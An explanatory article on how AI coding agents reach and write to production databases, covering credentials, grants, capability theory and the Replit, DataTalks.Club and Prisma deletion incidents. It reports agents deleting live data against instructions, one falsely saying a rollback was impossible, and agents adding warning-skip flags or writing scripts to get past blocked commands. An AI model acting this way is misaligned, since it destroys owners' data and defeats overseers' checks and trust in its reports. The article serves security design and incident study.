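# Can an AI system gain write access to a production database on its own, or only through permissions granted by humans?

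## What does it take to write to a production database?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a database client, to work towards a goal in several steps. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and companies use them to answer customers or maintain servers. Much of that work involves a database, where a service stores records such as its orders, users or payments. Writing to a database means adding, changing or deleting rows, or removing whole tables. Whether an agent can do this without anyone's permission depends mostly on how ordinary programs get access to databases, because agents usually get access in the same way.

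The production database is the live one that a running service and its users depend on. Teams usually keep other copies too. A development copy sits on a programmer's own machine or a shared test server and holds invented or outdated data, so it can break without much harm. A staging copy is for testing changes, and it resembles production as closely as is practical so that a faulty change fails there first. All of these databases typically run the same software with the same tables, so a command that empties a table in a test copy would also empty it if run in production. Often only a different address and password separate them. A team that reuses one password everywhere, or whose staging settings still point at the live address, has lost that separation and may not notice.

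### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. It can act because a program around it, the harness, treats some of that text as commands. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models. The developer first describes each tool to the model: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The model can then emit a tool call, a structured piece of text like this one:

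```
{"name": "run_sql",
 "input": {"query": "UPDATE purchases SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 1182"}}
```

The harness reads the tool name and arguments in the model's call, runs the matching code and sends the result back. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, with the code running "on the application side". An agent repeats this cycle. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as models working for human users by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop".

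The tool call above contains no password because the code behind `run_sql` supplies it. The model receives only the tool's description and the result. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. In its example, a refund tool has no parameters and the code adds the order number. A database login is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. A model can therefore change a database without ever having read its password.

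With `run_sql`, the developer has chosen one database and one way to access it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a much more general tool, a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. An agent can use a shell to start a database client, run a script it has just written, or call a cloud company's command-line program, even if nobody has set up a database tool for it.

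### One write, step by step

Suppose the code behind `run_sql` contains the connection string below, a single line with everything a client needs to open a session. The string is made up, but it follows the format of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system.

`postgresql://app_user:secret@db.example.com:5432/orders`

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `postgresql://` | Identifies the kind of database, and so the protocol to use |
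| `app_user` | The database user name under which the client logs in |
| `secret` | The password for that user |
| `db.example.com` | The host, meaning the machine on which the database server runs |
| `5432` | The port, a numbered entrance on that machine |
| `orders` | Which of the server's databases to open |

The line doesn't show what `app_user` may do once connected, or whether this is the live database or a copy.

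When the harness runs the update, the client first needs a network path to the database. It looks up the address of `db.example.com` and tries to open a connection to port 5432. Many production databases are on a private network behind a firewall, so connection attempts from outside get no answer. Reaching the server is separate from logging in. PostgreSQL's *Database Connection Control Functions* describes a function that reports whether a server is accepting connections, even without a correct user name or password. A developer can also block network access on the agent's side. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows a setting under which the commands that Codex runs in its sandbox, a closed-off environment, have no outbound network access unless the developer opts in.

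The server next authenticates the client. PostgreSQL keeps a file of rules for this. Each rule matches a connection type, a range of client addresses, a database and a user name, and specifies how the client must prove its identity, often with a password. PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication* describes authentication as establishing who the client is and whether it may connect under the user name it asked for. But a password shows only that the client has the password. A nightly billing job, an employee and an AI agent that all send `app_user` and `secret` look the same to the server at this step.

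Then the server checks the privileges of `app_user`, which needs the right to update the table `purchases`. `app_user` also needs the right to read the table, because the server has to look through the `id` column to find order 1182. If either right is missing, the server returns an error and changes nothing.

Finally, the server executes the command. It finds the row, changes the status and commits the change, which makes it permanent and visible to every other session. None of these four steps checks whether anyone wanted the change. If the model had left out `WHERE id = 1182`, the server would have marked every purchase as shipped. The agent also has no general way to undo the change. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them so that a developer can restore them, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, those snapshots cannot cover actions on databases and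 other remote systems. Recovery then depends on the database's own backups.

### Roles and grants

PostgreSQL attaches rights to roles. A role can act as a user, as a group of users or as both, as PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* explains. The role that creates a table normally becomes its owner, and at first only the owner and the superusers (administrators to whom the privilege checks do not apply) can do anything with it, according to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*. Any other role needs a grant. Two lines are enough to set up a reader and a writer:

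```
GRANT SELECT ON purchases TO report_user;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON purchases TO app_user;
```

`SELECT` is the right to read rows, `INSERT` to add them, `UPDATE` to change them and `DELETE` to remove them. An agent connected as `report_user` can add up the month's sales, but if it sends the update from the earlier example, the server rejects it, regardless of how the model words the query or what instructions it was given. The same update succeeds if the agent is connected as `app_user`. A team that followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task needs, would grant a reporting agent only the rights in the first line.

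Permissions in a real database are harder to read than these two lines. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a role has the rights granted to it directly, the rights it gets from the groups it belongs to, and the rights that every role on the server has. If an administrator adds `report_user` to a group that can write, `report_user` can write too with the usual settings, even though the line that looks read-only is still there.

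The right to drop a table, which means deleting the table itself along with its rows, comes with ownership, and nobody can grant it separately. With the two lines above, `app_user` could delete every purchase but could not drop the table. In small projects, however, the application often creates its own tables, and then `app_user` owns them and can do both. Owners can also grant rights to others, so an agent logged in as the owner could give write access to a role that had none, with one more line of SQL. A person set up the owner's account, but the agent would have issued that grant, so a permission can depend on access a human set up without a human having granted it directly.

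### Whose access the agent uses

The account `app_user` is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. A web shop has to record orders at any hour, so its program must be able to log in with no human present and no code from anyone's phone, and the account's role nearly always has permission to write. Programmers try to keep the password out of the source code, which many people read and copy. They often put it in an environment variable instead, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The variable that holds a connection string is usually named `DATABASE_URL`.

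On a developer's machine, these values often sit in a `.env` file, a plain text file in the project folder with one name and value per line. The application loads this file when it starts. Careful teams keep it out of the shared code repository, but any program running under the developer's account can normally still read it from the disk.

When a developer starts a coding agent in a terminal, the operating system treats the agent's commands as the developer's own. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the developer's laptop is connected to the company's private network, the agent's commands usually travel over that network as well. If the developer has logged in to a cloud account and the login is still valid, the agent's commands can use it. Claude Code has permission modes in which it asks before running a command or a classifier blocks risky ones.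 But those checks run in the harness, and a command that gets past them reaches the database in the same form as any other.

The agent may not have to look for a password. When a connection string lacks one, the PostgreSQL client library checks an environment variable and then a password file in the user's home folder. If either contains the password, the agent can log in with a command that gives only the host and the database, and the password won't appear on the screen or in the model's text.

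On Unix systems, each process also automatically inherits environment variables from the process that started it. Security Boulevard's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code* (2026) describes an example. A developer who runs Claude Code through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, may put keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, into the settings so that the tool can contact the model. Every shell command the agent runs then receives those keys, so any AWS command runs with all the permissions of the developer's AWS identity. This carries little risk if the identity can only use Bedrock, but if it belongs to an administrator, the developer has given the agent administrator access just to connect it to the model.

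By default, commands run by OpenAI's Codex inherit variables from the developer's shell. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that these variables routinely contain database connection strings. The developer can instead start from an empty environment and add back only what the task needs. Codex also has a filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. The filter checks only names, so it would miss `DATABASE_URL` and `PGPASSWORD`, the variable from which PostgreSQL's client reads a password.

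The web version of Claude Code is stricter about access to git, the system that stores versions of code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the real git credentials never enter the sandbox where the agent works. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request and attaches the proper token before passing it on. The agent can therefore use git from inside the sandbox but cannot copy the credentials or use them elsewhere.

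*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can get authority: a user delegates it, or the agent has its own identity. An agent running in a developer's terminal has delegated authority in about the loosest form possible, because the developer hands over all their access at once, probably without thinking of it as delegation. A separate account for the agent takes more work to set up, but the database's logs can then show which changes came from the agent, and an administrator can give the agent fewer rights than the developer has.

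### The route beneath the database

A database is also a set of files on a disk, which companies often rent from a cloud or hosting provider. A company manages its disks, machines and backups by sending commands to the provider, with a token as proof of identity. Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

These commands bypass the roles and grants. On AWS, for instance, a caller with the right AWS permission can delete a managed database with `aws rds delete-db-instance`, without a PostgreSQL login. Amazon offers a deletion lock and a final backup, but a caller with enough permissions can turn off the lock and decline the backup. At other providers, a similar command deletes the storage volume that holds the database's files. This also deletes the `GRANT` lines, which are stored with the tables.

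Deleting a disk is a crude way to write to a database because it can't make a specific change, such as marking order 1182 as shipped. An agent with the right cloud permissions can sometimes make such changes too, because the provider's commands may also let it set a new password for the database's administrator account and then log in normally.

A token's scope is the set of actions and resources for which it is valid, and it is often far wider than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where programmers store code. With one common kind of token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. Similarly, a hosting token that covers a whole account gives access to every database in it. A developer can give an agent a read-only database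 role but leave such a token in the same project folder, where the agent could use it to write.

### Reach, credential and privilege

On either route, a write fails unless three conditions hold at the time. The agent needs a network path from wherever its commands run to the database server or the provider's interface. It also needs a credential (a password, key or token) that the receiving system accepts as proof of who is calling. Finally, the identity behind that credential needs the privilege to make this particular change, whether through a grant, ownership, superuser status or the scope of a token.

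An agent's ability to write to a production database depends on what its model, harness and tools can do together. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the operations it can cause the system to perform, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. By this definition, an agent can meet all three conditions even if its model never receives a password.

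The conditions can also arise separately. The network team may have opened the path so that developers could work from home, a developer may have left the connection string in a `.env` file, and an administrator may have granted `app_user` its rights years before the company used any agents. People created each of these conditions, but possibly none of them decided to let an agent write to the live database.

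## What would it mean for an AI to gain access on its own?

An agent might write to a production database without being asked to, or it might write using access that nobody gave it. People describe both as an AI acting on its own, but either can happen without the other. A human may have granted all the permissions an agent used to make an unwanted write, and an agent may take a password that nobody gave it in order to complete a task a human assigned.

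### Four sets of actions

Comparing four sets of actions helps to keep such cases apart:

- N, the actions that the task needs
- I, the actions that the database's owner intended the agent to take
- P, the actions that the systems permit with the accounts and credentials people gave the agent
- D, the actions that the agent actually took

Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an agent to mark order 1182 as shipped. The owner gives it the `app_user` login, which can read, add, change and delete orders, and tells it not to delete anything. The agent updates the order. It also looks through the other orders and deletes some cancelled ones to tidy up. Then it finds an administrator's password in an old script and uses it to drop the orders table.

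| Action | Needed (N) | Intended (I) | Permitted (P) | Done (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 1182 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mark it as shipped | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read the other orders | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete cancelled orders | no | no | yes | yes |
| Drop the table | no | no | no | yes |

Excessive permissions are P \ N, everything in P that is not in N. Here they include reading the other orders, which the owner didn't mind, and deleting orders, which the owner did mind. They exist as soon as the owner hands over the login, even if the agent never uses them.

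An agent breaches an instruction when it takes an action that is in D and P but outside I, and that the owner had told it not to take. Deleting the cancelled orders is a breach. If the owner had said nothing about deletion, the deletion would still have been unintended, but the agent would not have disobeyed anyone.

The actions that exceed the agent's granted privileges are D \ P, which here means dropping the table. The server carried out that command too, because the password was correct. P therefore has to cover only the logins that people gave the agent. If P covered everything the server accepts, an agent could rarely exceed it except through a software bug.

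An agent can also exceed its privileges while doing what the owner wants. If the owner had supplied a read-only login by mistake, the agent might have used the administrator's password, which the owner had not authorized it to use, to mark order 1182 as shipped.

The boundaries of these sets aren't always clear. For example, a developer who starts an agent in a folder has arguably given it the password in that folder's `.env` file. Several people's intentions may also count. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user who sets a task from the company that deploys the agent. The user may ask for something that company policy prohibits, or the company may connect a tool that this user has no right to use. The paper argues that holding a credential settles little, and that the question is whether the right person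 authorised this particular action for this task.

"Authorised" has two common meanings, and a classic text on computer security uses both. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authorising as granting access. But it also calls a change to stored information unauthorised if it happens "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", whether or not the change breaks a rule that the system enforces. It adds that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The agent in the shop had been granted the right to delete orders, but its deletions were still unauthorised in the second sense because they were unwanted. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the agent had authorisation. The law has further tests.

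### Least privilege and excessive agency

The principle of least privilege is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. It applies to users as well as programs, and its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. In the terms above, P should be no larger than N. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) says that any extra right needed for an action should also end as soon as that action is complete.

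For a nightly billing job, a programmer can work out the necessary permissions once by reading the code. This is much harder with an agent, because the permissions it needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. An administrator who sets the agent's permissions in advance doesn't know about either request.

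Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much narrower permissions reduce an agent's exposure, using 600 office tasks in six departments of an invented company. Each task was labeled with the permissions it required, out of a possible 15, and riskier permissions counted for more in the total. Compared with giving an agent all 15, limiting it to its department's permissions removed only 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a classifier that predicted what each task needed raised the figure to 84.4%. Part of that reduction was a mistake, since the classifier withheld at least one required permission on 21% of the test tasks. Still, most of the exposure in this test came from permissions that suited the department but that the individual task didn't need.

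OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security flaws, has a name for the broader problem. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) describes a weakness that lets a system do damage when its language model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the reason for that output. It traces the weakness to one or more of three causes:

- Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do more than the job requires. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for example, but picks an extension that can also change and delete them.
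- Excessive permissions means that a tool has too many rights in the system behind it. OWASP's example is a tool for reading data that connects to a database with an account that can also insert, update and delete.
- Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming it.

The shop had all three. The agent could run any SQL command when it needed only a tool for marking orders as shipped, `app_user` had the right to delete, and nobody had to approve a deletion. Fixing any one of these could have saved the cancelled orders. But taking away `app_user`'s right to delete would not have saved the table, because the agent dropped it from a different account. An audit of the agent's own account can miss this kind of risk.

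### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro distinguish a program's permission from its authority. Permission covers the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice may send messages to Bob and keeps sending him copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it, even though nobody has broken a rule and a list of Bob's permissions would not mention the file.

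An agent's authority can exceed its permissions by a long way. Suppose that a company gives an agent read access to one code repository so that it can answer questions about the code:

1. The agent has permission to read every file in the repository.
2. One file contains a deployment token, which a script uses to install new versions of the software.
3. The hosting provider accepts this token for any command on the company's account, including commands that delete or replace the machine on which the database runs.

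The agent has permission only to read one repository. If it also has a network path to the provider, its authority includes destroying the production database.

The token matters because it is both a piece of text and a right. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) describes a capability, a ticket that gives whoever has it access to an object, as "permissions encoded as information". Because a copy works as well as the original, systems normally keep capabilities where ordinary programs cannot read them. The company in the example has put one in a file that the agent is allowed to read, so the agent can use it to write to the database.

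Miller and Shapiro describe object-capability systems, in which a program can get a reference to an object only by creating the object, receiving the reference when it starts, or getting it from a program that already has it. They summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that two groups of programs with no link between them cannot create one. An agent in such a system could not use references to reach a database it had no link to. These limits don't apply to plain data. If a program can work out a number, it can have it, even if the number is someone's private key. Passwords and bearer tokens are also data, so an agent can get them by reading or guessing them.

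Commands differ in how much authority they need. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no access to any others. In practice, both commands run with all the user's rights. Like `cp`, a coding agent in a developer's terminal opens files itself using the developer's rights, but it also chooses which files to open.

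Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority. For an agent with access to real systems, least authority is the more useful reading. The company in the example gave its agent almost as little permission as it could, but the database was still at risk.

To work out an agent's authority, an analyst has to judge how the programs between the agent and the database behave. A cautious analyst assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The analyst can narrow the "maybe" by considering how some of the programs actually behave. For example, if a proxy keeps the deployment token and forwards only requests to install a new version, the agent's authority is smaller than the token's scope. Relying on the model's behaviour in the same way is risky. Christodorescu and colleagues point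 out that a check that correctly refuses access 99% of the time still fails in 1% of cases, which an attacker can exploit.

### The access matrix

Before giving an agent a new right, a careful administrator might want to know whether that right could lead to write access later, after any number of further steps. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned this kind of question into mathematics in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They start with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Subjects count as objects too, so they also have columns. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe run the first and read the second. Leaving out the empty columns for Sam and Joe, the matrix is:

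| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes through commands. A command can first test whether certain rights are present, and it then carries out a list of simple operations. It can enter a right into a cell or delete one, and it can create or destroy subjects and objects. The command by which Sam lets Joe read a file looks like this:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
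  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks that right, and otherwise it is safe. Most useful systems are unsafe in this sense, since owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the others can spread the right without their help.

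### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. In their proof, an access matrix simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed table of moves to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

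Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the matrix, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. The machine's current state is also a right, and it sits with the subject whose cell the machine is reading. If the tape begins with W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the matrix is:

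| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Each move of the machine becomes a command. Suppose that when the machine is in state q and reads symbol X, it writes Y, moves left and switches to state p. The matching command checks that one subject owns the next and that the next has both q and X. It then replaces q and X with Y and enters p for the subject on the left. In the matrix above, s2 ends up with Y and s1 with W and p. When the machine moves past the last cell in use, another command creates a new subject, so the matrix can grow without limit, just like the tape.

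The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every matrix could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. The argument holds even for one fixed set of commands that imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program.

This theorem concerns whether a right can leak anywhere. An administrator would more often ask whether a particular agent can gain a particular right to a particular database. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that this narrower question is undecidable too. They also found two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands.

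### Rules that make the question decidable

The result changes if the commands have to follow stricter rules:

| Rules | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| No deleting or destroying | No |
| No deleting or destroying, and only one condition per command | Yes |
| One simple operation per command | Yes |
| No creating of subjects or objects | Yes, but probably very slowly |
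| Take-grant rules | Yes, in linear time |

The results on systems that never delete or destroy appear in *Decidability*, a set of university lecture slides from 2014. Harrison and colleagues proved the results for systems with one operation per command and for systems that can't create subjects or objects. They called the one-operation systems too limited to be realistic, since such a system can't create a file and record its owner in the same command. Without creation the matrix stays finite, so an algorithm could in principle check every possible matrix, but the number of matrices grows enormously with the number of subjects and objects.

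Other researchers looked for a particular set of rules that was useful and still easy to analyse. They developed the take-grant model, in which subjects and objects are points in a graph and an arrow from one point to another carries a list of rights. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

- Take: if x has the take right to y, and y has a right to z, then x can acquire y's right to z.
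- Grant: if x has the grant right to y, and x has a right to z, then x can give y that right to z.
- Create: x can make a new point and have any rights to it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has.

Only subjects can apply the rules, while objects such as files are passive. Rights can still move in unexpected directions if two subjects cooperate. In one of Snyder's examples, *a* can grant rights to *c* but can't take rights from it, and *c* has a right to *b* that *a* lacks. To get that right, *a* creates a new object *d* and gives *c* the right to grant rights to *d*. Then *c* grants *d* its right to *b*, and *a* takes that right from *d*. Similarly, one agent could put a password in a shared folder for another agent to read.

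Whether x can ever get a right to y then depends mostly on connections in the graph. Some point must already have the right, and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows must link that point to x. An algorithm can check this in linear time, so doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work. Bishop notes that this holds even though subjects can create any number of new points.

The repository example fits this model if the analyst draws an arrow for what a reader can get out of the repository. The agent has a take right to the repository, and the repository, through the token, has a right to the database host, so one use of the take rule gives the agent that right. Snyder would call this theft, which in his model means acquiring a right that no original holder granted, regardless of anyone's motives. He proved that theft is possible only if the thief can obtain the take right to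 something that already has the right in question. So in practice, access to the place where a credential is stored can matter as much as the credential's own scope.

### What the theorem means for a real deployment

The 1976 theorem rules out a single method that works for all possible systems, but people can still analyse a particular system or design one with rules that are easy to check. Harrison and colleagues warned against concluding that nobody can ever prove a system safe, and Miller and Shapiro complain that this misreading is common. Real computers also have limited storage, so whether one is safe is decidable in principle, though not necessarily practical to determine.

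A company with an agent is more likely to have a simpler problem, an incomplete graph. The path in the repository example runs through a code host, a hosting provider and a database, each with its own list of permissions. The token in the file may not be on any of those lists, and if the graph has no arrow for it, a linear-time algorithm won't find the path.

These models also assume that software enforces its rules correctly, so a proof that an agent can't acquire a right under the rules doesn't rule out the agent acquiring it through a bug. A finding that a system is unsafe shows only that some sequence of permitted steps would give an agent the right. The agent may never take those steps or even notice them.

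### Four routes to a write

An agent can end up making a write that the owner of a production database never wanted in four main ways:

- Access given and misused: people gave the agent a login that can write, and it uses the login for something the owner didn't intend. The action is inside P and outside I. The choice of action may be the agent's own, but the access came from people.
- A credential found: the agent comes across a password or token that nobody meant it to have, and uses it. The action is outside P but was within the agent's authority all along. People created the credential and left it within reach, though they never gave it to the agent.
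- A break-in: the agent exploits a software flaw or guesses a password. Here nobody has granted the access or left it lying around, which makes this the clearest case of an agent gaining access on its own.
- Use by an outsider: someone without access gets the agent to write for them, for example by planting instructions in text that it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. The access came from the owner and the idea from the outsider.

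One incident can involve several of these routes. An outsider's planted text might, for example, tell an agent to search a repository for tokens.

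## Why do agents write to databases they were told to leave alone?

People often give an agent a login that can write to the live database and then tell it not to write. The database will still accept the agent's commands, so only the instruction prevents a write. Three deletions in 2025 and 2026 show how this goes wrong, each for a different reason.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent about nine days building an app there. He declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes to the software, and told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

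A company can enforce a freeze by withdrawing its programmers' right to install new versions, but Lemkin could only give the agent instructions in a chat window. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, though they may not all have concerned the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the same number from a video about the agent's errors, which included filling a database with 4,000 invented people. On 20 July, after his data was restored, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

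Replit used one database per app for both testing and live customer data, and its agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had never imagined that testing and live data would share a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the main facts. Fortune quotes him as writing that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which he called unacceptable.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. He tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, but it may have been a plausible wrong answer, since SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

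Replit then began giving each app separate development and production databases, and limited the agent to the development database by default. This would have saved Lemkin's records even if the agent had ignored every warning, because its commands would have gone to the development database. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to a real freeze.

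Outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the deletion because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also considers "production" an inflated term for such a new app.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live system behind its course platform, including a database with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev described the events in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

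He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform assumes that it has built nothing yet. Grigorev was adding a second website to the same Terraform project, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart. Then:

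1. He had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore planned about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent had begun creating them before he stopped it.
2. He asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. In the interview he says he also told it explicitly that the rest was production and that it must not touch it.
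3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as simpler than removing duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and servers around it, and the automatic backups he had counted on. AWS staff restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that customers can't see. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows.

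Grigorev and the agent both treated the command as a clean-up of duplicates, which it would have been if the state file had not changed, so the agent didn't simply defy its instruction. Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`.

### A production database in the wrong field

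In late July 2026 a developer let Claude Opus 5 work on a personal website, and the agent wiped the site's database, which was stored in Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service. The developer wrote on Reddit that it took ten minutes and that weaker models had never done this, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in Russian, in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

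The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through scripts called migrations. Each migration makes one change, such as adding a column. To work out what the structure should be, Prisma can replay all the migrations in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the developer has to supply the address of a database to use.

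The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of scripts. This deleted users, reviews and about 130 entries on software tools. Two tables weren't recreated because the old scripts didn't include them. Backups and other sources held most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site.

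Antipov mentions no order to leave the data alone. The developer had allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The developer didn't intend for it to wipe everything, but the agent broke no stated rule. Madden, who leads the engineering team at Prisma, blames such losses on tools, not agents. He was promoting a new version that has no shadow database, but he is right that one misplaced address should not be enough to erase a database. Even with the old version, a login without permission to drop tables would have prevented the loss.

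The developers did not name the exact logins, but their accounts show where the access came from:

| Case | Access the agent used | Who supplied it | What the system permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The platform's connection to the app's only database | Replit, as part of its service | Deleting live records during development work |
| DataTalks.Club | The AWS access available on Grigorev's laptop | Grigorev, by running the agent there | Deleting the database, its backups and the surrounding network, with no deletion lock |
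| Supabase | The production database's connection string | The developer | Dropping and rebuilding every table |

None of the three agents exceeded its granted privileges. All of them made unwanted writes with access that people had given them.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

An agent told not to delete anything can still delete data if its database account has the `DELETE` right, because the server enforces permissions, not instructions. The model receives the instruction as text alongside code, error messages and query results, and the instruction only makes some tool calls less likely. Once the model has produced a call, nothing checks it against the instruction unless somebody has built a component that does. Removing the right would block every attempt, whereas the model has to follow the instruction at each step of a task that may have hundreds.

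An instruction also needs interpretation. PostgreSQL knows tables and roles, but it has no idea which database a company regards as production. The agent has to work that out from names, addresses and files, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one.
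- It is overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve.
- An outsider redirects it through prompt injection.
- The model is pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

The Supabase deletion looks like an honest mistake. Anthropic's internal incident log includes agents attempting migrations on a production database, which the company attributes to overeagerness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A separate check blocked the attempt.

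Warnings inside a tool are hardly better than instructions if the agent can dismiss them. In Madden's example, a command stops before destroying data and prints an error message naming the option that skips the warning. An agent trying to get the command to succeed may add that option. He also mentions a request to change one field that ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed at production. Blocking particular commands has a similar weakness. Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that could not run a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He concludes that the agent should have no route to production, although he accepts some of that risk in his own one-person project.

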